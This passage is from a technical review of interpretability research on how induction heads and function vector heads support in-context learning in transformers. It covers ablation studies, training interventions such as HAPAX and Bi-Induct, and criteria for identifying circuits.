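They also tested ordinary classification tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1 percent of induction heads cut this benefit by 64 percent, compared with 12 percent for random heads. For film-review sentiment the cut was 113 percent, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without. The exception in Llama was hate speech detection, where removing the top 1 percent had no more effect than removing random heads.

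Removing 1 percent of heads lowered accuracy most on the letter tasks. A second experiment suggests that these induction heads matter mainly because they read earlier labels and other tokens around the examples, rather than because they help the model see literal repeats such as those in `X H X H`. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked some of their attention. In the letter tasks, they stopped the final colon, for example, from attending to the labels after earlier colons, while the heads could still compare letters. Llama's accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3 percent, most of the way to the 59.7 percent it reached without the heads. InternLM2 did slightly worse with the attention blocked (72.1 percent) than without the heads (73.4).

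But this doesn't show that they matter because they perform induction. The FV heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would disable those heads too.

### Removal with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types of head directly in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B). They gave each head an induction score and an FV score, removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads by mean ablation, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in every prompt.

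The first round simply removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing FV heads did the most damage, followed by induction heads and then random heads. The gap between FV and induction heads shrank as more heads were removed.

This round doesn't separate induction heads from FV heads well, because the two scores are correlated. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by FV score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was only 5 to 15 percent. Yet in most models the top FV heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,000 heads, a typical top FV head would therefore rank between 50th and 100th by induction score. A researcher who removes the top 20 induction heads may miss all the top FV heads, but removing the top 100 will probably take out many of them, and the researcher may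 then blame the damage on the loss of induction.

Removal with exclusion is meant to prevent this. To remove 50 induction heads from the model with 1,000 heads, the procedure is:

1. Give every head both scores.
2. Set aside the 20 heads with the highest FV scores, which are the top 2 percent.
3. Rank the remaining heads by induction score and take the first 50.
4. Replace the outputs of these 50 heads with their averages, and measure accuracy.
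5. Do the same in reverse, removing 50 FV heads but sparing the top 20 induction heads.

When heads that were both induction and FV heads were left in place, removing the other induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, it had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing the other FV heads still reduced accuracy considerably. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the accuracy loss in the first round came from removing heads with both properties.

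In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models got larger. Higher FV scores don't explain this, because the scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the size of each head relative to the whole model affects FV scores, but that wouldn't explain why the gap widens.

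Excluding the shared heads also leaves their role unclear. If a head both matches prefixes and carries task information, removing it doesn't show which of the two few-shot performance depends on. Yin and Steinhardt credit the FV property because heads with only that property still matter. This inference about the shared heads is sensible, but it relies on the behaviour of heads outside that group.

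The overlap doesn't easily explain Crosbie and Shutova's results either. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 15 percent overlap between the two top-2-percent lists is three heads. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, at most about three of the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed were top FV heads, and perhaps none were. Those few would have to account for most of a 32-point loss. Repeating the removals on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, but leaving the top FV heads in place, would test this.

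### What an average over tasks hides

The choice of tasks is at least as plausible an explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the prompt, so copying can produce it. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of the 45 tasks they used for scoring and testing as abstractive, including translation and naming the country a park is in. Copying earlier answers doesn't solve most of these, although a few, such as sorting news by topic, reuse labels from the examples. An average over all 45 tasks will therefore favour heads that help with abstractive tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also plot results for each task, but their main conclusion is about the average.

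Results from tasks that consist entirely of copying support this explanation. When Bajaj and colleagues had models reproduce lists of letters, removing one induction head had almost no effect, but removing ten or more hurt performance clearly more than removing random heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* reports that SpiritLM, a speech model, completely lost its ability to learn from examples how to read a sentence aloud when its top induction heads were removed. SpiritLM is an adapted version of Llama 2 7B, one of the models in which Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy. The task, the additional training on speech and the method of choosing heads could all contribute to the difference.

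Heads that help on one task and hurt on another might also appear to do nothing when their effects are averaged over both. The group of cancellers that Wang found to help with antonyms worked against correct answers on capital cities.

Even on a single task, average margin and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In one of Wang's settings, removing writers and cancellers together lowered the average margin by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when a few large losses pull the average down while many small gains turn wrong answers into right ones.

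The number of heads removed can matter just as much. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on letter patterns like Crosbie and Shutova's. On sequences with a pattern, removing the top induction head had minimal effect, removing three improved performance on some tasks, and removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns. These differences would not show up in an experiment that starts by removing 1 percent of heads, or ten heads.

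### Two measures with opposite rankings

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals with exclusion on 10,000 ordinary texts and measured the token-loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had a larger effect than removing FV heads, although the gap shrank in larger models. Below 160 million parameters, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, because Olsson and colleagues had relied on the token-loss difference.

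FV heads also matter for ordinary text. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9 percent of the heads in a 3-billion-parameter transformer, again with exclusion, and measured the increase in loss at every position. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. The increase from removing FV heads then stayed roughly constant along the text, while the increase from removing induction heads grew.

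A constant increase disappears when one loss is subtracted from the other. These invented figures, in nats, show the effect:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| FV heads removed | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.30 |

Without FV heads, the model predicts worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference is unchanged. The measure therefore shows which heads become more useful as the context grows, and it can miss heads that help throughout the text. For example, a head that detects the document type from the first fifty tokens would help the model use its context, but much of that help would cancel out when one loss is subtracted from the other.

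Olsson and colleagues' removal results, which rest on this measure, therefore don't settle which heads matter most even for predicting ordinary text.

### Whether the scores favour FV heads

A head gets a high FV score if its output makes correct answers more likely on few-shot prompts, and Yin and Steinhardt then test whether removing it makes correct answers less likely on few-shot prompts. FV scores should therefore predict the effect of removing a head better than induction scores, which only measure where a head attends in random text.

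Yin and Steinhardt guard against the most direct form of this problem by computing the FV scores on 26 tasks and testing removal on 19 others, so a head couldn't score well just because it suited the test tasks. The FV score also measures how well a head restores the answer on a spoiled prompt, which is different from testing what happens when the head is removed on an intact one. But the FV scoring prompts and the test prompts both consist of ten pairs and a query, while the induction score is computed on a sequence of random tokens with no task.

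Removing FV heads seems unlikely to have disrupted only the form of the model's answers and not its ability to infer the task, because Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average over the few-shot tasks, which keeps the shared format. This is a second concern because Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors these heads write mostly carry the question format.

This concern applies more to Crosbie and Shutova, who took their averages from ordinary sentences in a language-inference dataset. Replacing a head's output with these averages may also remove what the head contributes to recognising a few-shot prompt, which could make the induction heads look more important than they are for matching and copying alone.

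Selecting both types of head in the same way would make the comparison fairer. One could rank heads by how much their prefix matching helps on few-shot prompts, for instance by blocking that attention in one head at a time. One could also find the important heads first and then examine what they do, as Bansal and colleagues did. They found that the important heads partially overlap with induction heads, which suggests that induction heads contribute more than Yin and Steinhardt's average implies, but they had no FV scores to compare.

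The FV score can also miss heads that the task needs. It measures the effect of inserting a head's *average* output, so a head that fetches a different word for every query will score low, since its outputs largely cancel in the average. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows that such heads can be essential. The task was to continue patterns like ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, Gemma 2 2B was right 1 percent of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86 percent. Zeroing nine "retrieval" heads at the last position reduced accuracy with the same vector to 13 percent, because the model still had the rule but could no longer fetch the item.

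Neither score is designed to find heads that prepare the input for other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes "context matching" heads, whose outputs indicate which of several hidden rules currently governs a synthetic sequence. Zeroing these heads reduced the model's accuracy sharply, and much more than zeroing the same number of other heads did. It also made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often, so part of the performance attributed to induction heads depends on earlier heads.

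Whether FV heads and induction heads are distinct depends partly on the definition of induction. Yin and Steinhardt found low overlap between FV heads and heads that match literal tokens. But according to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, earlier work found a correlation of 0.82 between FV heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of repeated tokens. Many FV heads might count as induction heads under this looser definition, which Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis needs.

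### What the MLPs contribute

All these rankings compare heads only with other heads, so they don't show how much few-shot performance depends on heads overall. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70 percent of the heads before average accuracy fell noticeably. They could remove only about 20 percent of the MLPs when the prompt had no examples, and about 10 percent when it had some. Without examples, removing 70 percent of the heads and 20 percent of the MLPs together lowered average accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

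The percentages aren't quite comparable. OPT-66B has 64 MLPs, one per layer, and 4,608 heads, so removing one MLP takes out much more of the model than removing one head. The MLPs also have more parameters in total, about 43 billion compared with the heads' 22 billion. A model missing some of its MLPs may do worse because it has lost knowledge or basic language skills, which it needs with or without examples.

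Bansal and colleagues found that with zero or one example, removing any single MLP from the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks about the same or better. With five examples, most tasks had important MLPs in both the early and late layers. Early MLPs may therefore help process the examples before later heads use them, although Bansal and colleagues don't test this. Individual results were also erratic, and on two of the tasks, removing one late MLP could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

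Heads and MLPs probably also depend on each other. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* proposes that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate "repetition neurons", MLP units that make the model repeat itself. If so, removing the heads also stops these neurons from activating, and the measured effect of the heads includes the neurons' contribution.

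### Models that grow or repeat their layers

Kapl and colleagues provide the closest repetition of Yin and Steinhardt's experiment. They trained three 3-billion-parameter designs on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second, a *grown* model, started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, with each copy training independently after that. The third, a *looped* model, ran its middle block of eight layers twice, so it applied 36 layers but had only 28 separate ones. (Its true parameter count is therefore about 2.45 billion.)

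In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The main pattern therefore holds in newly trained models with different designs. However, the nineteen test tasks were again mostly abstractive, with only three extractive by Yin and Steinhardt's classification.

The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads but spared the top FV heads, both models lost more few-shot performance and more of their token-loss difference than the ordinary model. Late in a text, removing induction heads hurt the two models' predictions more than removing FV heads did, whereas in the ordinary model removing FV heads hurt more throughout. Growth copies early induction heads into later layers,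 which may partly explain why the grown model relied on them more.

This suggests that better models still need induction heads. The grown model, which relied on them more, was also about 7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model on school maths problems with eight examples in the prompt. With that many examples, the looped model's lead had nearly disappeared. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The effect of removing FV heads, relative to the ordinary model, also varied between designs and model sizes.

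## Whether in-context learning can develop without induction heads

Removing heads from a trained model shows which heads it uses now, but not which ones it needed during training. Induction heads might form early, and later heads might learn to represent tasks by building on them. If the later heads eventually work without the induction heads, removing the induction heads after training would do no harm, even though in-context learning would never have developed without them. Conversely, a trained model might fail without its induction heads only because they formed first and other parts came to depend on them, while a model that never had them could have learned the same tasks another way. To find out whether in-context learning needs induction heads to develop, researchers have to follow heads through training or change the training itself.

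### Which parts appear first

Yin and Steinhardt measured the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector (FV) heads near step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, whereas FV scores rose slowly until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared and, like FV scores, kept rising.

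Early in training, many of the strongest FV heads had induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. These scores then fell as their FV scores rose. None of the heads that ended up as induction heads had a high FV score earlier.

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model first learns the simple induction mechanism, which helps it learn the better FV mechanism, and it stops using the first once the second works. This fits the order in which the two kinds of heads appear, but it doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

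The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with something else. Such a head would still do induction, but its induction score would fall because its attention also serves other purposes. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without high induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy a lot, which would be odd if FV heads relied on induction. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because they spared only the heads with the very highest induction scores. Most FV heads also score fairly high, so the removed heads may well have done some induction.

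If the stepping-stone conjecture is right, preventing induction heads from forming should make FV heads form late or not at all. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

Gao and Gao tracked how their label lookup develops across checkpoints of the 1B and 7B OLMo-2 models. Copying a repeated label came first. In the 7B model, the readers then began to keep their attention on the start of the prompt when no label repeats, and later to favor labels whose class matches the query. The 1B model never developed the readers and never learned the task, so a model that learns to copy labels won't necessarily learn to match them by class.

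Gao and Gao say that the parts' dependencies require this order, because a model can't hold back copying before it copies anything, or match classes before it has stored them. But not every step requires the one before it, since their small transformer learned to match classes without ever forming a gate.

### Interventions that last through training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* compares removing heads after training with removing them throughout training. The network had two attention layers and no MLPs. As in the later study by Singh and colleagues, it had to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled ones, but here the labels were random in every prompt, so memorising them didn't help. At first, the network guessed between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then several induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy jumped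 to 99.99 percent.

After training, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single second-layer head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98 percent accuracy with the others switched off, and the others together could compensate when it was removed.

The researchers then switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads from the start of training. Whichever head they left on, the network still reached near-perfect training accuracy, but the jump came later. The extra heads therefore speed up learning on this task but aren't necessary for it.

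The same method, which the researchers call clamping, can hold any internal value fixed while the rest of the network trains. They used it to identify three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may produce the sudden jump. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had often assumed was easy. Smooth changes can look abrupt when their effects multiply. For example, if performance equaled the product of the three subcircuits' strengths, it would rise from 0.008 when each strength is 0.2 to 0.125 when each is 0.5 and 0.73 when each is 0.9.

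This task calls for matching and copying, so these experiments explain how induction heads form. They can't show whether a model needs induction heads to learn tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that in language models trained on ordinary text. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text and the architecture alone but ignores the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict:

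$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $U$ contains the positions where the pair $(x_{t-1},x_t)$ has not already occurred in the context. In `plum boat sock plum boat`, the second `plum` counts towards the loss because `sock plum` is new, but the second `boat` doesn't because `plum boat` occurred earlier. The model still receives every token as input.

Şahin and colleagues had tried more direct methods, which failed. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads on the training text, the pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position instead. In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Apparently, as long as copying helps predict ordinary text, models learn some way to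 do it.

For the main experiment, they used HAPAX to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens, with the same set-up as the Pythia models, and trained an ordinary model for comparison. HAPAX excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss. To measure copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and tested whether it could predict the last one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's.

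Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had no such effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 percent in the ordinary model, 93.5 percent with random masking and 13.3 percent with HAPAX. Copying appears to have partly recovered later, because the HAPAX model went from about a seventh of the ordinary model's accuracy at step 5,000 to about a third by the end.

The HAPAX model also did worse on tasks where the answer is in the prompt. Its accuracy at picking the first of five words was 17.1 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for the ordinary model.

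### Tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers. Naming the instrument a musician plays, for example, has only four, so the right answer will often appear among the examples, where a model could copy it. They therefore reran every task using only examples whose answers differed from the query's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

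| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages and answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

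The two models do about equally well with the standard examples. When the examples exclude the target, the HAPAX model does better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the ordinary model's standard score comes from copying answers, and that the ability to do abstractive tasks can develop when copying is weak.

Excluding the target from the examples probably makes HAPAX look better than it is, though. Film reviews are labelled either "positive" or "negative", so if the right answer is "positive", all five examples now end in "negative". A model that learned from those examples would answer "negative" and be marked wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task falls from 64.6 to 2.7 percent, while the HAPAX model's rises from 17.4 to 36.8 percent.

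The HAPAX model improves when the answer disappears from the examples, which should not happen if the model merely didn't copy. The masking rule may explain the improvement. HAPAX keeps the loss only where the next token has never followed the current one before, so the model learns to predict something new. Every answer in a few-shot prompt comes after the same punctuation, so the model has in effect learned to avoid the answers already given.

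The most convincing results therefore come from tasks where answers seldom repeat and excluding the target changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for the ordinary model. It also scored higher on plurals, by 76.6 percent to 63.9, and on capital cities, by 42.3 percent to 29.6. Its tendency to avoid earlier answers may help a little even here, but that alone can't produce the right capital.

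The two models also learned these tasks at about the same time. In two further pairs of training runs, accuracy with the target excluded stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose together in both models. The HAPAX model improved without the sudden rise in copying that precedes abstractive learning in the ordinary model. The order in which the two abilities appear in the ordinary model is therefore not enough to show that copying leads to abstractive learning.

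FV heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and its performance on abstractive tasks depended more on them than on heads with high prefix-matching scores. This counts against the strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, which says that FV heads can form only after well-developed induction heads. A weaker version is still possible, because the FV heads could have gone through a stage of weak prefix matching.

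A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that nearly repeat an earlier pair, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It identified these near repeats by the similarity of the tokens' input vectors, and it ignored 52.5 percent of all tokens. The resulting model could hardly copy, and its accuracy on random repetition was 89 percent below the ordinary model's. But it still scored 29.1 percent on capital cities, almost the same as the ordinary model.

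On average, however, the stricter model was worse on abstractive tasks, at 10.9 percent with the standard examples and 12.8 percent with the target excluded. The cause is unclear. Looser kinds of matching may matter, but the model also lost more than half of its training signal, and the control with random masking covers only the milder version.

### What the jump in token-loss difference measures

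In the two further ordinary runs, the token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed around 0.42. In the matching HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the models predicted late tokens worse than early ones. This makes sense because later tokens have more chances to repeat an earlier pair.

Şahin and colleagues also computed the measure using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model improved gradually, without a jump, and its result didn't differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from literal copying.

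This supports Olsson and colleagues on their own measure. If most of the fall in loss comes from copying, induction heads are a good explanation for most of it. But then the jump is weak evidence of when a model learns tasks such as naming capitals, so it can't support the broader idea that those abilities originate in induction heads.

The HAPAX model's lack of copying makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, its validation loss was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random masking. It typically gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the ordinary model did. So a model can learn abstractive tasks about as well as usual even though it predicts text much worse overall.

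### The prefix matching that remains

HAPAX weakens induction heads but doesn't eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, while only one did in the HAPAX model, and it did so gradually. Of the HAPAX model's ten best prefix-matching heads, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The remaining four could still be weak induction heads.

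Şahin and colleagues propose that some of this matching comes from the random starting weights. Models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads may respond to that information without being trained to. To test this, they took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained network rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the HAPAX model's three strongest prefix-matching heads were among the heads whose scores rose.

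The effect is real but small, and training accounts for most of the difference between 0.122 and 0.8. HAPAX may encourage prefix matching. At every position that counts towards the loss, the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token are wrong predictions for the next token. A head that finds those tokens and makes them less likely will reduce the loss, and it has to match prefixes to find them. Six of the ten best prefix-matching heads do roughly this. If HAPAX does encourage prefix matching, it separates abstractive learning from copying much more cleanly than from the matching half of the induction circuit.

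Still, the HAPAX model doesn't seem to use a weaker form of the usual circuit. Removing two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the same removals did less damage to the HAPAX model and less still to the stricter one.

HAPAX also doesn't discourage looser forms of induction, such as matching words by meaning, because these don't need a pair of tokens to repeat. The heads that copy whole words and their meanings scored about the same with and without HAPAX. If these heads count as induction heads, every result here is consistent with abstractive learning depending on induction.

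The models' size and short training also limit the conclusions. Average accuracy was only about 20 percent, and the runs ended at step 19,900, about a seventh of the way through Pythia's full schedule. According to Yin and Steinhardt's dates, FV heads have only just appeared at that point. If induction heads help FV heads develop further, the ordinary model might overtake the HAPAX model later in training. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, gave similar results, with the HAPAX model scoring 25.2 percent on the standard examples and the ordinary model 23.0. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to the 1B size, but the longer schedule remains untested.

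Preventing induction heads altogether would be a cleaner experiment. Şahin and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters by giving training tokens different weights. A model that small is unlikely to be much use for testing whether a model can learn to name capitals from examples.

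### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise is a list of 20 random tokens followed by the same list. A second version used reversed lists, and a third used a mixture of both. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

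This extra training didn't consistently improve few-shot learning, as it should have if induction heads were the limiting factor. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct version was always within 0.3 percentage points of the model trained only on natural text. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the results were similar at 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion. Bi-Induct models were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, though the gap shrank in larger models.

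Sabry and Belz report that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but their largest models, at 1 billion parameters, don't fit this claim well. At that size, the natural-text model had higher early peaks in its induction scores and more heads with a positive score (12, compared with 6 in the version trained on forward copies). At the two smaller sizes, Bi-Induct did produce induction heads "earlier", by which they mean in lower layers of the finished model. They don't claim that the heads formed sooner in training.

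They also removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in performance on the 19 simpler tasks:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copies, induction heads removed | Forward copies, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
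| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models lost the most, and Sabry and Belz conclude that these models rely on a few important induction heads, while models trained with Bi-Induct have redundant ones. The results of removing random heads make this conclusion less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads was 10.4 points worse than removing random heads in the natural-text model, but 14.1 points worse in the model trained on forward copies. In one case, removing random heads improved performance by 17 percent, which also suggests a lot of noise.

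The choice of heads is another problem. These models have at most 24 heads per layer, and 2 percent of 24 is less than one, so the rule presumably selected one head in every layer, whether or not that layer had a real induction head. The paper's main text also compares removing these heads only with removing random ones, and it doesn't mention excluding FV heads from the removals, a step that Yin and Steinhardt took. Some of the damage could therefore come from removing heads that act as both induction and FV heads.

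Bi-Induct shows that extra copying practice is a poor way to improve few-shot learning, at least in models of this size. It is weaker evidence about whether induction heads are necessary. Literal copying could predict nearly a third of ordinary text, judging by the share of tokens that HAPAX ignores. A model trained on such text already gets plenty of copying practice, so more might add nothing even if few-shot learning couldn't develop without induction heads.

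## How to tell one circuit from many mechanisms

Suppose removing fifty heads ruins a model's few-shot accuracy. Those heads might be the whole mechanism, a sample from a larger population, or one circuit among several, which the chosen tasks happened to require. A single removal can't distinguish these cases, but a wider range of experiments can separate them more clearly. The table gives a strong version of each position, because weaker versions fit almost any result.

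| Experiment | Induction heads do most of the work | Function vector (FV) heads do most of the work | Several circuits | One procedure, many heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a set of heads | Removing induction heads hurts all few-shot tasks, even if the FV heads stay | Removing FV heads hurts most, even if the induction heads stay | Each set matters only for some tasks | One head costs little, many together cost a lot |
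| Keep only that set | Induction heads and the heads that feed them are enough | FV heads are enough, given later layers that apply the vector | The set can do only its own tasks | A handful falls short, and performance grows with the number kept |
| Carry the set to new tasks | The same heads copy new content | The same heads write a different vector | New tasks need other heads or connections | The procedure carries over, though some of the heads may change |
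| Look for tasks that separate two sets | Every task needs the induction heads | Every task needs the FV heads | Removing one set breaks one task, removing the other breaks another | Two random halves of the population matter for the same tasks |
| Prevent the set from forming in training | Few-shot learning fails or comes late | Few-shot learning fails or comes late, even if copying develops | Only some tasks suffer | Other heads take over the same procedure |

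The learning-algorithm and Bayesian accounts have no column, because they predict a model's answers and not which heads produce them.

Most of the disputed evidence concerns the first and last rows. Removal with exclusion counts against the first column on the average few-shot task, and HAPAX counts against it on tasks such as naming capitals. The fourth row gets less attention, although it is the most direct way to show that there are several circuits. If removing one set of heads breaks translation but not copying, copying may just be easier. To rule that out, removing another set must break copying but not translation.

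Even then, the result shows two sets of components, such as the token heads and concept heads of Feucht and colleagues, but not necessarily two algorithms. Two algorithms should also respond differently to the same change in a prompt. For example, label matching and gradient descent would respond differently to an example repeated ten times.

### Three criteria for a circuit

For the second row, researchers need a standard for what "enough" means. Many use the three criteria that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. They attributed this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

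Let $F(S)$ be the model's average margin when only the heads in $S$ work normally and the rest have their outputs replaced. Let $M$ be all the heads and $C$ the proposed circuit. The criteria are then

- **faithfulness:** $F(C)\approx F(M)$
- **completeness:** $F(C\setminus K)\approx F(M\setminus K)$ for every subset $K$ of $C$
- **minimality:** for every head $h$ in $C$, there is some $K$ in the rest of $C$ such that $F(C\setminus K)$ and $F(C\setminus (K\cup\{h\}))$ differ a lot.

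The circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model. Removing any of the circuit's parts should affect the circuit and the whole model in the same way. Each head in the circuit should also matter to performance in at least one version of the circuit with other heads removed.

A toy model with two useful heads shows why a circuit should be tested for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The model's margin is 2 nats if head A or head B works and 0 if neither does, so removing only one head doesn't change it. The circuit {A} is faithful because it reaches the full 2 nats. It isn't complete, because removing A reduces the circuit's margin to 0 but leaves the model's at 2. The circuit {A, B} is complete, and it is minimal because each head matters once the other is removed. If the model had a third head that did nothing, adding it to the circuit would violate only minimality.

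Published circuits don't always meet such standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar criteria into tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had coded by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In a group of ten heads that each add 0.2 nats, no single head is indispensable either. Removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.2 nats, and removing all ten raises it by 2 nats, which is the sum of the individual effects. Removing A or B alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 2 nats. Comparing the sum of the individual effects with the effect of joint removal therefore shows whether the heads each add part of the total or can replace one another.

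In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together, using the heads in layers 22 and 23 that they hadn't yet assigned a role. With rare-word labels such as `quil`, the single-head effects summed to −0.01 nats, but removing all the heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats. Removing some of the heads raised the margin when the others were intact, but not when the others were also removed. The single-head effects alone would have suggested that this group hardly mattered.

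Head B could make up for head A in two ways. B might always write the answer, so a second copy adds nothing. Or B might start writing it only when A fails, which researchers call self-repair. To tell these apart, one can remove A with B free to change, then again with B's output held at its normal value. If performance drops only when B's output is held fixed, B compensates through self-repair.

The label lookup seems to show less compensation than the 70 percent that *The Hydra Effect* reported. When Gao and Gao patched the two heads that encode the query's class, the margin fell by 0.53 nats. When they also held the late MLPs at their normal values, it fell by 0.66, so the MLPs had been offsetting about a fifth of the change. In Llama, patching twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.86 nats with rare-word labels, and by 1.09 when the later heads and MLPs were held fixed.

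But the later layers don't always compensate. In Qwen, they pass on and strengthen most of what the readers write, so the same kind of hold reduced the readers' effect. These experiments also changed the heads' outputs instead of removing them, so the results are hard to compare directly with the 70 percent figure. It is still unclear how much self-repair goes undetected in few-shot removal studies, and no standard correction would fit all heads.

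The brakes could produce something that looks like self-repair. Removing a reader leaves less copying for the brakes to suppress, so they suppress less, which offsets part of the loss without any backup head taking over. Removing readers while holding the brakes' outputs fixed would test this.

### Keeping only the label lookup

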